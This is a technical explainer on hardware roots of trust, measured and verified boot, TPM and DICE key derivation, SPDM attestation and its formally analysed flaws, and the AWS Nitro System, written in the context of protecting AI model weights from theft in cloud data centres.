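# Hardware roots of trust and attested boot in hyperscaler AI servers

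## Firmware, model weights and the need for a trusted starting point

A hardware root of trust is a small security chip, or a block inside a larger chip, from which a computer starts checking its own code when it powers on. The code it checks is firmware, the low-level software on a server's components that runs before and beneath the operating system. The hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest cloud data centres, build such hardware into their servers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has its Nitro chips, Google has Titan and Microsoft has a design named Cerberus. Caliptra is an open design that chip makers can build into their own processors. This hardware can keep a server from starting on altered firmware. It can also sign a statement of which firmware the server started with, so that a remote machine can check it before sending the server anything valuable.

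An AI company's main asset is its model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. RAND (2024) noted in a study of weight theft that a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves. A developer that serves its model from a rented cloud has to load the weights onto machines that somebody else owns, repairs and administers.

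### From storage to accelerator

RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. That is more than the memory of a single accelerator (a chip that does the model's arithmetic, such as a GPU) can hold, so the serving software splits the weights over several.

The weights start out as encrypted files on a drive or a networked storage service. Cloud storage normally encrypts everything it holds, which protects the data if someone steals a drive. Google (2024), in its account of its server security hardware, says that it never stores the keys persistently on the machines the drives are attached to. But any server with permission to read the files receives them decrypted. The owner of the weights can add another layer by encrypting the files before uploading them and keeping the key. Red Hat's *Enhancing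 AI inference security with confidential computing*, a vendor publication, describes such a scheme, in which the model stays encrypted until it reaches a machine that has passed attestation.

Next, the serving program reads the files into host memory, the server's main memory, and decrypts them there. On a conventional server, the weights are now unencrypted in memory, and the decryption key is there too for at least as long as the program needs it. The key may be more useful to a thief than the weights, because a terabyte takes a long time to copy out unnoticed, whereas a typical key is 32 bytes long and decrypts every encrypted copy the thief can reach. *Security Model*, from Cohere, an AI company that sells hosted models, states that without special protection the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory.

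The processor then copies the weights into the accelerators' own memory over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-in devices. The weights stay there while the model is in service because the accelerators reread them for each piece of output. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* therefore warns that protecting the main processor alone is not enough.

Confidential computing, a family of hardware features that encrypt or isolate memory while a program is using it, can shorten the parts of this path where the weights are unencrypted. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes extensions to a Graphcore accelerator that isolate the model from an untrusted host and keep it encrypted outside the accelerator. The arithmetic still needs unencrypted numbers, so at least one chip has to hold them, and someone must decide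 which machines may have the key. The approach in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) depends on that decision. As Anthropic summarises it, only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read the data. Anthropic gives the security of model weights as one of its two main reasons for wanting this.

### The other computers in the server

A server contains many small computers besides its main processor. Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, the public draft of a US government standard, speaks of tens or hundreds of microcontrollers with programmable firmware in a single system. Even some power supplies and fans have one. The components that matter most for weights are these:

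| Component | What its firmware does | What altered firmware could do |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Prepares memory and devices, then loads the operating system; part of it stays in memory afterwards | Change the operating system as it loads, or read memory while the server runs |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets operators control the server remotely, even with no operating system running | Restart the server or, on some boards, rewrite the boot firmware |
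| Network card | Moves data in and out; may supply code that the main processor runs during boot | Copy data out, or intercept a connection |
| Accelerator | Manages the chip and its memory; may also supply boot code | Expose the weights in accelerator memory, or attack the host |
| Drives and their controllers | Store and return data | Return altered files, or attack the host |

Most of these devices can read and write host memory without going through the main processor, which lets them move data quickly. A hardware filter, the IOMMU, limits which addresses each device can reach, but boot firmware and the operating system configure it. Altered boot firmware can leave the filter open. It can also change the program that loads the weights so that the program sends them to a second destination as well as the accelerator, without breaking any encryption.

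Altered firmware also survives the usual fix for a compromised machine, which is to wipe the drives and reinstall. The main processor's boot firmware normally sits in SPI flash, a memory chip on the circuit board that reinstalling the operating system does not touch. Regenscheid's draft notes that an owner can completely replace the operating system and its loader while leaving the platform beneath intact. This is convenient for the owner, but it also preserves any changes an attacker has made to the platform. Routine updates may not remove those changes either. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) notes that owners may update a device's firmware rarely or never in its lifetime.

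Detecting altered firmware from the operating system is unreliable for a similar reason. *Firmware Resiliency*, from the open firmware project OpenPROT, notes that firmware runs below the operating system and so can evade ordinary security tools. A scanner running on the operating system reads the flash chip through a path that the altered firmware may control, so it may receive a clean copy instead of the real contents. On x86 processors, some firmware also keeps running after boot in System Management Mode, whose memory the operating system cannot normally inspect.

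### Checking code and recording it

If the operating system cannot verify the firmware, something that ran earlier has to. That earlier code must also be verified, and so on back to a component that everyone trusts without a check, called the root of trust. Regenscheid defines it as a component the system relies on to behave as expected because the system cannot detect its misbehaviour. Designers therefore keep it small and hard to change, typically by fixing its first instructions in the chip at manufacture. A discrete root of trust is a separate chip on the circuit board, and an integrated one is a block inside the processor or accelerator.

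Boot starts at the root of trust and proceeds in stages, each of which loads the next. In verified boot, each stage checks the next stage's digital signature and runs it only if the check succeeds. In measured boot, each stage records a cryptographic hash of the next stage's code or configuration, called a measurement, and runs the code regardless of the hash.

Suppose an attacker changes one byte in a 16-megabyte boot image, from 74 to 75 in hexadecimal. In x86 machine code, that can turn "jump if equal" into "jump if not equal", so that a security test passes when it should fail. The change gives the whole image a different hash. Under verified boot, the preceding stage computes the new hash, finds that it doesn't match the one the manufacturer signed, and stops or loads a backup copy, so the altered code never runs. Under measured boot, the preceding stage records the new hash and continues.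 The server starts as usual and runs with the reversed test in place unless somebody reads the record and acts on it.

Measured boot has an advantage over a bare signature check when an attacker installs last year's firmware, which has a valid signature and a known flaw. The signature check lets it run. *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification by Kelly, Edery and colleagues for the Open Compute Project (an industry group that shares server designs), therefore requires devices to block older signed versions by a separate mechanism. Measured boot records the firmware's hash, and whoever judges the record can reject that version the day after the flaw becomes public, without changing anything on the server. Signature checks and measured boot complement each other, and a server can use both.

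Sources use these terms inconsistently. Kelly and colleagues and AWS call verified boot "secure boot". Google calls its signature checks "trusted boot", but *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, TianoCore's documentation for a widely used open-source boot firmware, uses the same term for recording measurements. A reader told only that a server has trusted boot therefore can't tell whether altered code could have run on it.

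Attestation gives another party a signed report of a machine's identity and measurements to check. Sealing uses the same measurements locally. The security chip encrypts a secret so that it can be decrypted only after an approved boot. In the one-byte example, the altered server would start under measured boot, but its sealed secret would stay encrypted. Google uses sealing for credentials that belong to a single machine. However, a legitimate firmware update changes the hash just as an attack does, so the operator has to seal the secret for the new version in advance or keep another copy, which also needs protection.

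### Who reports, who judges and who acts

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a reference document of the internet's main standards body that divides attestation among three roles. The attester is a machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with expected values and reaches a verdict. The relying party uses the verdict to decide, for example, whether to admit a device to a network. For hosted model weights, the attester is the AI server and the relying party is the service that holds the decryption key.

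The document gives a similar example, in which a manufacturer ships devices that run a machine-learning model and wants to stop others, possibly including its customers, from seeing the model. Each device attests to a service run by the manufacturer. If attestation succeeds, the service releases either the model or a key to a copy already on the device. In a cloud, the model's developer is the customer and the cloud company owns the hardware. The developer may also depend on the cloud company for the attestation policy, which lists the acceptable measurements, because few outsiders know which firmware a custom server should run.

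Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to fill several roles. A cloud company that runs the servers, the verifier and the key service can use attestation to keep tampered machines out of its own fleet. But its customer learns only that the company is satisfied with the servers. To get independent assurance, the customer must run the verifier or choose somebody else to run it, and must have some reason to believe the expected values are correct.

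An AI server is what the document calls a composite device, whose trustworthiness depends on an appraisal of every part. The document's example is a large network router with many slots, in which the main slot collects evidence from the others and passes it on. Similarly, appraising a server with eight accelerators and a network card requires evidence from each of them, as well as from the main processor's firmware.

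### Protection, detection and recovery

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of the draft above as Special Publication 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018). It says that firmware defences should protect against unauthorised changes, detect those that happen anyway, and recover quickly and securely. In the 2017 draft, protection mainly means accepting an update only after checking its signature. Detection means noticing that code or critical settings have become corrupt, and recovery means restoring them to a sound state. The draft warns that restoring the version the attacker exploited may allow the same attack again.

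The standard mainly addresses destructive attacks, such as firmware that leaves thousands of machines unable to start. Recovery can return a server to service, but it cannot retrieve stolen weights. A model owner who wants to keep weights confidential therefore depends on protection and detection, and detection helps only if it happens before the server receives the key.

### Whom the checks have to stop

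RAND's study lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories, and reports that attackers have used the vast majority of them. Most of the important threats to a server's firmware come from five kinds of adversary.

Remote intruders break in over the network, and according to Google they often start by taking over the account of an employee or contractor. An intruder who controls the operating system can try to install altered firmware, or an old version with known flaws, to keep access after the operating system is reinstalled. If the model weights are already in host memory, however, the intruder does not need to tamper with firmware to steal them.

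A bare-metal tenant rents a whole physical server without the cloud's usual layer of isolating software. Google warns that such a tenant could probe every peripheral for a vulnerable one, hide code in it, return the server and attack whoever rents it next.

Technicians with physical access have a legitimate reason to open a server. They could replace a flash chip, attach a device to the PCIe connectors or a debugging port, or chill a memory module and carry it away before its contents fade. The equipment can be cheap; RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device.

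A supplier, or someone who intercepts a shipment, can alter firmware before the server reaches the data centre. Kelly and colleagues say that cloud companies cannot rely on procurement agreements, or on attestation alone, for the integrity of what they buy. NIST recommends using hardware roots of trust to check devices at successive stages of the supply chain. Tampering this early is hard to detect because there may be no earlier, clean state to compare with. If the supplier itself signs the malicious firmware and lists its hash as genuine, both the signature and the measurement will match.

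Cloud administrators can push firmware to many machines, change settings and, in some designs, read a customer's memory. Google requires several people to approve sensitive administrative actions, so that one rogue or stolen account cannot carry them out alone. The 32 experts RAND interviewed differed widely on how feasible physical and supply-chain attacks are, but those who commented on insiders generally considered them a significant risk. Administrators may also control the verifier and its list of approved measurements. A dishonest administrator could then add the hash of altered firmware to the list, and the firmware would pass verification even though the server's security chip was working as designed.

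## How boot code is measured and the result signed

A verifier can rely on its list of approved hashes only if the hashes it receives are the ones the server took during boot. Altered firmware runs on the same server that stores those hashes, so it could try to replace its own hash with the genuine firmware's. Two standards from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, prevent this. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that stores the hashes in registers that software can't overwrite. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) derives keys from the hashes, so altered code never receives the genuine code's keys.

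### A register that software can only add to

Each TPM register is big enough for one hash, which is 32 bytes with the common SHA-256 function. The boot registers start at zero when the machine resets. Software can't write a value of its choice into them. It can only hand the TPM a measurement, and the TPM then updates the register by this rule:

`new = H(old || measurement)`

H is a cryptographic hash function, and || means joining two strings end to end. After three boot stages with measurements m1, m2 and m3, the register holds:

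`H(H(H(0 || m1) || m2) || m3)`

Changing one byte of the second stage changes m2, which changes the middle hash and the final value. Swapping m1 and m2 also changes the final value, because a different string goes into the innermost hash. Two different boot sequences could in theory produce the same value, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256. In practice, the 32-byte final value therefore identifies both the content of the measurements and their order, however many there are.

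Boot code is measured before it runs, so the hash of altered code is already in the register when that code starts. The code can add more values, but to hide the alteration it would have to find one that returns the register to the value genuine code would have produced, which would take about 2^256 attempts.

A TPM has several registers, which helps to locate a change. TianoCore's *Looking Forward* gives the layout for a BMC with its own TPM, in which register 0 covers the boot loader, register 1 the configuration and register 8 the operating system. For finer detail, the server also keeps an ordinary log of every measurement. The log needs no protection because the verifier recomputes the chain from it and compares the result with the register value that the TPM has signed, so a false entry produces a mismatch.

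### Keys that depend on the code

According to *DICE* (Tao, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021), a TPM is too expensive, uses too much power or takes up too much board space for many small devices. DICE needs less hardware: a secret unique to the chip, a small piece of trusted code, and a latch that blocks access to the secret until the next reset.

Android's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* documentation describes the secret as a random value that typically sits in fuses from the time of the chip's production. At reset, only the DICE code can read it. That code hashes the next boot stage and mixes the hash with the secret. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) allows two formulas, where UDS is the unique device secret and CDI, the compound device identifier, is the result:

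`CDI = H(UDS || H(code))`

`CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(code))`

HMAC is a hash function that takes a secret key as a second input and, according to the standard, protects the device secret better than a plain hash. The DICE code then erases its copies of the device secret, closes the latch and passes the CDI to the next stage, which cannot compute the device secret from the CDI.

Each later stage repeats the calculation, with its own secret in place of the device secret:

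`next secret = HMAC(current secret, H(next code))`

*Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (2023) describes DICE as a running combination of measurements, much like the TPM's, that starts from the device secret. Because of that secret, only the chip can calculate its DICE secrets, whereas anyone with the list of hashes can calculate what a TPM register should contain. Each stage must also erase the secret it received before handing over control, or the next stage could use it.

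A stage can generate a public and private key pair from its secret. The same code on the same chip gets the same pair at every boot without having to store it. If the code changes, the secret changes and so do the keys.

This protection doesn't extend to the DICE code, because nothing measures it. In some chips the manufacturer can update that code, and the Trusted Computing Group says such an update normally leaves the CDI unchanged, so the owner has to trust the manufacturer's update process. The standard also requires that, while a chip's debug port is on, any attempt to read the device secret must fail or return an unrelated value, such as zeros.

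If a bug in approved firmware exposes its CDI, an attacker can derive the same keys and impersonate that firmware, even after the device boots different firmware. A patched version gets a new CDI and new keys, which ends the exposure as long as verifiers stop accepting the old keys.

### Certificates from the chip maker

A signature shows only that somebody had the matching private key. To connect the key with a real chip, the verifier needs certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) describes a chain with three links:

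1. The company that provisions the chip, usually its maker, signs a certificate for the chip's identity key.
2. The identity key signs a certificate for an attestation key.
3. The attestation key signs the measurements.

The verifier already holds the maker's public key and checks each signature in the chain, starting from that key. The maker's private key never needs to be on the server.

In a DICE device, the first stage after the DICE code derives the identity key from its CDI. It then measures the next stage, derives an attestation key from the CDI and that measurement, and signs a certificate for that key. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes certificates of this type that contain the security chip's serial number and a measurement of its firmware. A verifier can therefore learn which firmware the security chip is running before it considers the chip's report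 on the server. Caliptra's chain is longer but follows the same principle.

The first stage after the DICE code has to stay stable, because changing it changes the identity key, so the maker's certificate no longer matches. Tao and colleagues warn that fixing a bug there may mean recalling the devices to issue new certificates.

The Open Compute Project also lets a device's owner add its own certificate chain, or replace the maker's chain if, for example, the device lacks room for both. If a cloud company has replaced the maker's chain, a customer renting the server has only the cloud company's word that the chip is genuine.

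### Fresh questions and signed answers

Signatures and certificates stay valid when copied, so a server could boot correctly on Monday, save its signed report, boot altered firmware on Tuesday, and send Monday's report. To prevent this, the verifier includes a new random number, called a nonce, in every request, and the device must include it in the data it signs. The verifier would then reject Monday's report because it contains the wrong nonce.

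The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standardises this exchange between components. It comes from the Distributed Management Task Force (DMTF), an industry standards body. The party asking is the requester, for example the main processor or the BMC, and the device that answers, such as an accelerator, is the responder. An exchange for measurements normally goes as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a protocol version, optional features and cryptographic algorithms.
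2. The requester fetches the device's certificate chain and checks it. If it has a stored copy, it can ask for a hash of the chain and compare.
3. The requester may challenge the device to sign a nonce, which proves that the device has the private key.
4. The requester asks for measurements, with another nonce, and asks the device to sign them.
5. The device returns the measurements and the signature. The requester checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected values.

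The SPDM specification recommends the challenge in step 3 before any request for measurements, but *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023) found that the integrity of signed measurements does not depend on it. Integrity depends on the signature in step 4, which SPDM makes optional. Without a signature, anything on the path between the two components could have written the response, so a verifier learns almost nothing from unsigned measurements, even though SPDM allows it to accept them.

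SPDM also lets the device maker decide what a measurement contains. It may be a hash of the firmware, a version number or a configuration setting. The verifier needs to know which, because an attacker can alter the code without changing the version number.

Version 1.1 of SPDM added encrypted sessions between components, so the requester can exchange data with a device after checking it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification describes how SPDM software can run elsewhere on a chip and request signatures from Caliptra.

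When the verifier is on another machine, a component on the server must relay the messages. Google uses the BMC, among other components, and gives it no special trust. A compromised BMC can drop a response, which makes the check fail, but it can't alter one without invalidating the signature. A nonce does not stop a tampered server from forwarding the challenge to a genuine machine and returning that machine's response. A later section covers this attack.

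### One altered stage, seen by the verifier

In explicit attestation, the verifier reads a signed report and judges it. Implicit attestation instead uses a key that the machine can use only if it booted the right code, so the verifier accepts successful use of the key as proof, without reading a report.

In this example, a server has three boot stages, and an attacker has altered stage 2. The hashes are made up and four digits long, whereas a real SHA-256 hash has 64 hexadecimal digits. The TPM register starts at 0000, and the chip's device secret is 7c55.

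| | Genuine boot | Stage 2 altered |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of stage 1 | 3f1a | 3f1a |
| Measurement of stage 2 | 82c7 | **19b4** |
| Measurement of stage 3 | d05e | d05e |
| TPM register after stage 1 | 6b20 | 6b20 |
| TPM register after stage 2 | e914 | **47fd** |
| TPM register after stage 3 | a3c8 | **5e71** |
| DICE secret of stage 1 | 91e0 | 91e0 |
| DICE secret of stage 2 | 2d6f | **c83b** |
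| DICE secret of stage 3 | 70a9 | **14f2** |

Stage 3 is genuine and has the same measurement in both columns. Its register value and secret still differ because both also depend on the earlier change.

With a TPM, the verifier receives a signed register value of 5e71 instead of the expected a3c8. The log lists 3f1a, 19b4 and d05e, and recomputing the chain from those entries gives 5e71, so the log is accurate. The problem is in stage 2, where the log shows 19b4 instead of the expected 82c7. If the attacker changes that entry to 82c7, the recomputed value becomes a3c8, which does not match the signed register. The verifier can still detect a problem but cannot identify which stage caused it.

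With DICE and explicit attestation, the verifier receives a valid certificate chain. Stage 1 has not changed, so its identity key still matches the maker's certificate. Stage 1 measured stage 2 before running it and put the hash, 19b4, in the certificate for stage 2's key. The verifier still rejects the server because 19b4 is not on its list. The altered stage 2 cannot make itself a certificate containing 82c7 because it does not have stage 1's private key. But it can put any hash in the certificate for stage 3, so the verifier has to disregard everything after the 19b4 entry.

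For implicit attestation, suppose a model's owner recorded stage 3's public key during a genuine boot and used it to encrypt the key that decrypts the model's weights. The matching private key is derived from the secret 70a9. The altered server has the secret 14f2 instead, so it derives a different private key and cannot decrypt the weights' key. The owner sees only that the server has not started serving the model, and cannot tell from this whether the server was altered or is broken.

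If the server also used verified boot, stage 1 would refuse to run the altered stage 2. The verifier would then probably get no answer under either form of attestation.

The two forms differ most when firmware changes for a good reason, such as a security patch. If the patch's hash is 19b4, then under explicit attestation the owner can cover every patched server by adding that one hash to the list. Under implicit attestation, the patch changes the keys on every server. Because each chip has its own device secret, an owner with 10,000 servers needs 10,000 new public keys.

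Sealing has the same difficulty with updates. Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a set of rules for using DICE, says that sealing works well only with some form of verified boot. A designer can then tie the key to whoever signed the code, which stays the same across updates, instead of to the exact hash. Google's Titan handles updates with keys tied to firmware versions.

### Changes after the check

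Boot measurements are reliable only if the code a machine measures is the code it runs. Suppose a security chip reads firmware from flash and approves it, then lets the processor read the flash again to load the firmware. An interposer, a piece of hardware inserted between the components, could supply genuine code for the first read and altered code for the second. The signature check would succeed and the measurement would match, but the altered code would run. The interval between checking code and using it is called the time-of-check gap.

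The usual remedy is to read the code once into memory that an attacker cannot change, then check and run that copy. Tao and colleagues call it crucial that the DICE code start the same in-memory copy it authenticated.

Boot measurements leave a second, much longer gap because they describe code before it starts. If an intruder exploits a bug in approved firmware after boot and modifies it in memory, the TPM register and the DICE secrets keep their boot values. The Open Compute Project allows attestation at any time in a server's life, including at regular intervals, but a server that has not rebooted will normally return the same boot measurements under a new signature. The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurements may be months old. Google checks each machine just before assigning work to it, which catches a machine that has rebooted into the wrong code since the last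 check but could miss a change made only in memory.

### What researchers have proved about DICE and SPDM

A protocol that appears sound can still fail because of a programming error or an unforeseen sequence of messages. Formal analysis uses software to check for such failures, either by proving that a property holds in every case of a mathematical model or by finding a counterexample.

Tao and colleagues wrote and verified an implementation of the DICE code and the first stage after it. They proved that it follows the specification, avoids memory errors such as buffer overflows, and does not pass the device secret directly to its outputs. They also proved that its sequence of instructions and memory accesses does not depend on the secrets, which blocks attacks that infer a secret from timing. They tested it on a small microcontroller, where its code size and boot time were the same as,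 or close to, those of an unverified version.

The proof applies to the C code, so it assumes a correct compiler. It also assumes that the chip's latch works and that the manufacturer issues certificates only to genuine devices. The threat model includes an attacker who can tamper with flash and the chip's connections, but it excludes supply-chain attacks and fault injection (disturbing a chip's power or clock to make it skip a check). Those omissions matter for model weights in somebody else's data centre, because the checks have to stop technicians and suppliers as well.

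SPDM is harder to analyse because its specification is almost 200 pages of prose and does not state explicitly which message may follow which. In a 2023 paper, Cremers and colleagues built four separate models of version 1.2.1 and gave the attacker full control of the connection between the components. They proved that signed measurements arrive as the device sent them, and that the main ways of setting up an encrypted session authenticate the two sides. They left out how the modelled parts interact because the combined model was too large for their tools.

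*Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024) combined the parts of SPDM 1.2 into one model and found an attack that arises from their interaction. It affects devices that support two ways of starting a session. In the first, which uses certificates, the two sides create a new shared secret during the exchange, and the requester does not have to prove its identity. In the second, which uses a pre-shared key, both sides already hold a secret from manufacture, and the requester proves its identity with a final message calculated from that secret.

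The attacker starts a certificate-based session, which creates a new secret shared with the device. It then uses that secret to calculate and send the final message of the pre-shared-key method. The device checks the message against the keys it stored for the session, finds a match, and treats the attacker as a partner that holds the pre-shared key, although the attacker never had it.

The attack makes a device mistake who is communicating with it, but does not forge the device's measurements. In a server, an intruder on the internal connections could use it to gain access to a device that accepts commands only from its proper host. Cremers and colleagues carried out the attack on libspdm, DMTF's reference implementation, and found the same flaw in an implementation written in Rust. DMTF rated the flaw critical, at 9.0 out of 10, and released a patch about two months after the report. With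 the patch, the device records how a session started and rejects a final message from the other method. DMTF also changed the standard.

The public record of the flaw, *CVE-2023-31127* (2023), lists versions of libspdm before 2.3.1 as affected. The researchers successfully attacked 2.3.1 itself, so an operator who relied on that record could leave a vulnerable version in place.

Cremers and colleagues then proved that the corrected protocol authenticates both sides in every session method and preserves the integrity of measurements, meaning that the requester receives what the device sent. The proof does not cover whether the device measured its firmware correctly, which depends on the device's boot code and hardware.

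They also reported that weaknesses from their first study remained at the end of 2024. SPDM puts few limits on the commands that manufacturers can add, and a badly designed one can undo most of the protocol's guarantees. The protocol authenticates keys but does not firmly link a key to a particular piece of hardware. The researchers also criticised version 1.3 for adding more ways to load keys into a device while the protocol is running.

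The standards have changed since these proofs. Lattice, a chip vendor, advertises implementations of SPDM 1.4 on its page *What is SPDM?*, and a proof about version 1.2 does not necessarily apply to version 1.4. Caliptra offers its DICE functions to the rest of a chip through a newer interface, the DICE Protection Environment. In a March 2024 talk, Mihalcea said the standard for this interface was still unfinished and could benefit from formal modelling.

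## Holding processors in reset until firmware is checked: the AWS Nitro System

AWS rents out computing capacity as instances. Most are virtual machines that share a physical server, and some, called bare-metal instances, are whole servers. AWS (2024) describes the Nitro System as the platform under every instance launched since the start of 2018. It consists of circuit cards designed by AWS, a security chip, and a small hypervisor, the program that divides a server among virtual machines.

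In the boot sequences of the last section, each stage checked the next and then handed over control. A Nitro server adds a separate computer that checks the main processors' firmware while those processors stay in reset, where they run no instructions.

### The Controller and the Security Chip

A Nitro server consists of a main board and Nitro Cards. The main board contains the Nitro Security Chip and the Intel, AMD or AWS Graviton processors that run customers' workloads. The Nitro Cards are small self-contained computers that handle networking, storage and management. They connect to the main board over PCIe and usually share its enclosure and power supply. One card, the Nitro Controller, manages the rest of the server.

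AWS sources differ on which component is the Nitro System's root of trust. *The components of the Nitro System*, AWS's step-by-step account of the boot, identifies it as the Controller. The Security Chip follows the Controller's instructions and extends the Controller's authority to the main board. However, AWS staff have described the Security Chip as the root of trust, as its name suggests. Wilson (2026) labels it "Hardware root of trust" in the conference slides *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, and Chandrashekar, in *Deep dive into NitroTPM and UEFI Secure Boot support in Amazon EC2*, traces the root of trust of Nitro's virtual TPM to the same chip.

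The step-by-step account better fits the definition of a root of trust, because the checks start with code in the Controller that nothing else verifies. If that code were faulty, a working Security Chip would not help, because it releases the main processors on the Controller's command.

### From power-on to the hypervisor

On the most recent hardware, according to AWS, a server boots in this order:

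1. The Controller starts from its boot ROM, which contains code fixed at manufacture. This code measures and verifies the first firmware in the flash memory attached to the Controller.
2. A TPM protects keys that the Controller needs to decrypt further keys and data. If the firmware is unchanged, the Controller can decrypt them and continue. If it has changed, the data stays encrypted and the server immediately goes out of service.
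3. The Controller checks the BIOS (the main processors' boot firmware), the BMC's firmware and all other system firmware. Meanwhile, the Security Chip holds the main processors and the BMC in reset through their physical reset pins.
4. The Controller instructs the Security Chip to release them, and they boot from the firmware it has just checked.
5. If the server is to host virtual machines, the main board loads the hypervisor from a read-only drive that the Controller presents to it over PCIe.

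The second step is a form of sealing. The Controller stores the whole server's firmware and the signed hypervisor on its own encrypted drive, and the drive's key depends on both the TPM and the Controller's verified boot. An attacker who got altered code past the signature check would therefore still have to get the key from the TPM.

If somebody changes one byte of the BIOS, as in the earlier example of a reversed security test, the Controller finds the change in step 3, before any main processor runs the altered code.

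Holding the processors in reset also helps with the time-of-check gap, because no software on the main board is running that could swap the firmware between the check and the release. An interposer could still return different firmware to the Controller and the processor, and AWS's account of the boot describes no mechanism to prevent this. Wilson says the Security Chip protects against physical attacks, but the slides do not explain how.

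The read-only drive prevents code on the main board from modifying the copy of the hypervisor that the server will load at its next boot. An intruder who breaks into a running hypervisor therefore can't use that copy to survive a reboot.

### What AWS has proved about its boot code

Nobody can patch a boot ROM after manufacture, so a bug in it may last as long as the chip. AWS says it has applied formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, to this problem. *Model checking boot code from AWS data centers* (Cook, Khazem and colleagues, 2020) reports a proof that 783 lines of AWS boot code contain no memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer.

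The code Cook and colleagues studied has two stages. The first reads its configuration from fuses and other hardware settings, copies the second stage from one of three sources, and starts it. They wanted a result that held even if the configuration was wrong. They report that, when vetting new hardware, staff routinely find that a supplier's BIOS has accidentally left a configuration register unlocked.

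The researchers used the C Bounded Model Checker, which searches for any input that would cause an error. Loops usually make this difficult, because a program might repeat one indefinitely. Boot code mostly loops over arrays of known size, so the researchers could set a limit for each of the 98 loops and have the tool confirm that no loop exceeded its limit. To represent faulty hardware, they also let every device return any value of the right type. The first stage had no memory errors for any configuration, any of the three sources and any second-stage program. The check took about ten minutes, and AWS says it runs automatically whenever developers change the code.

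The proof does not show that the first stage rejects altered firmware. The researchers replaced the cryptographic functions with stand-ins that could return any answer, which made the search easier and covered more cases. A boot program that ignored the result of its signature check could pass the same proof if it handled memory correctly. The proof also relies on simplified models of two memory-copying functions and does not cover errors inside the cryptographic code.

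AWS reports a similar proof for the Controller's network interface, showing that the code that interprets incoming management messages has no memory errors, whatever configuration file or network data it receives. This matters because the Controller is the server's only connection to the systems AWS uses to manage its fleet.

### Guarding firmware while the server runs

After boot, the Security Chip stays between the main processors and firmware storage. It intercepts all operations on the main board's local non-volatile storage and on slow management buses such as SPI and I2C, which connect parts such as flash chips and sensors. The Controller determines which firmware updates are allowed through.

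The chip also acts as a firewall on the PCI connection between the main processors and the BMC. Without it, an intruder who controlled the operating system could try to attack the BMC and use its privileges to rewrite the boot firmware, or an intruder who controlled the BMC could try to attack the operating system.

On a server that hosts virtual machines, the hypervisor keeps customers away from the firmware. The Security Chip is a second barrier if an attacker breaks out of a virtual machine and takes over the hypervisor. A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, so the tenant's operating system runs directly on the main processors. On an ordinary server, that operating system might be able to write to the flash chip. Google's warning about bare-metal tenants applies to this case.

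A tenant who tries to alter firmware on a Nitro server has to defeat two defences. The Security Chip prevents the main processors from updating firmware while the tenant has the machine. At the next reset, the Controller checks the firmware again before the processors start, so it should detect any change that got past the Security Chip.

AWS says this control over updates covers firmware on the main board and the Nitro Cards. It does not say whether the Security Chip also guards the flash memory on an add-in GPU card. AWS says more generally that the Controller manages the firmware loaded onto the server's other components, but gives no details for accelerators. This is a substantial omission for a server that holds model weights, because the accelerators hold the weights unencrypted.

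### Replacing code without a reboot

Boot checks apply to the code a server starts with, but AWS regularly replaces some of that code while customers' workloads are running. It can update each Nitro Card separately with signed software packages, and can replace the entire hypervisor without stopping the virtual machines running on it. AWS says customers barely notice the effect on performance, and that no security control has to be relaxed during the update.

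Live updates let AWS fix known flaws sooner, because it does not have to wait until every customer can tolerate a restart. But months after its last boot, a server may be running a hypervisor that was not on the drive when it started. The checks made at boot did not cover this new code, so the code's integrity depends on the signature check during the update and on who can obtain a signature.

AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes how the company reviews, signs and installs code. At least one other team member or stakeholder reviews each change, and so does an experienced engineer from a separate review programme. The change then goes through automated tests that developers cannot bypass. Only the automated release pipeline can use the private signing key, and it logs every use. A dedicated system then installs the new version in waves across AWS's data centres, and unusual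 behaviour triggers an automatic return to the previous version.

This process makes it hard for one dishonest engineer to put malicious code on many servers. It does not protect against someone who controls the pipeline, because their code would carry a valid signature. Automatic rollback also requires servers to accept some older signed code. AWS does not explain in this account how it stops an attacker from using rollback to reinstall a version with a known flaw.

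### NCC Group's review of the design

Most of what outsiders know about Nitro comes from AWS. The main exception is a review by NCC Group, a British security consultancy that AWS hired in late 2022. The Spanish edition of the report, *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), lists seven claims that AWS makes about its servers. In four of them, AWS says that its employees have no way to log in to a server or reach customers' data (covered in a later section). In two, it says that administrative commands always require authorisation and are always logged. In the seventh, it says that servers run only tested and signed software, and that no employee can install code on them directly.

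Redford and Kuan judged that the design fully supported all seven claims. On the seventh, they found that AWS's procedures would prevent even a malicious operator or Nitro developer from introducing unauthorised functions. They concluded that an attacker with an operator's access could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure. Such an attacker might interrupt some workloads, but the design has no command for reading customers' data.

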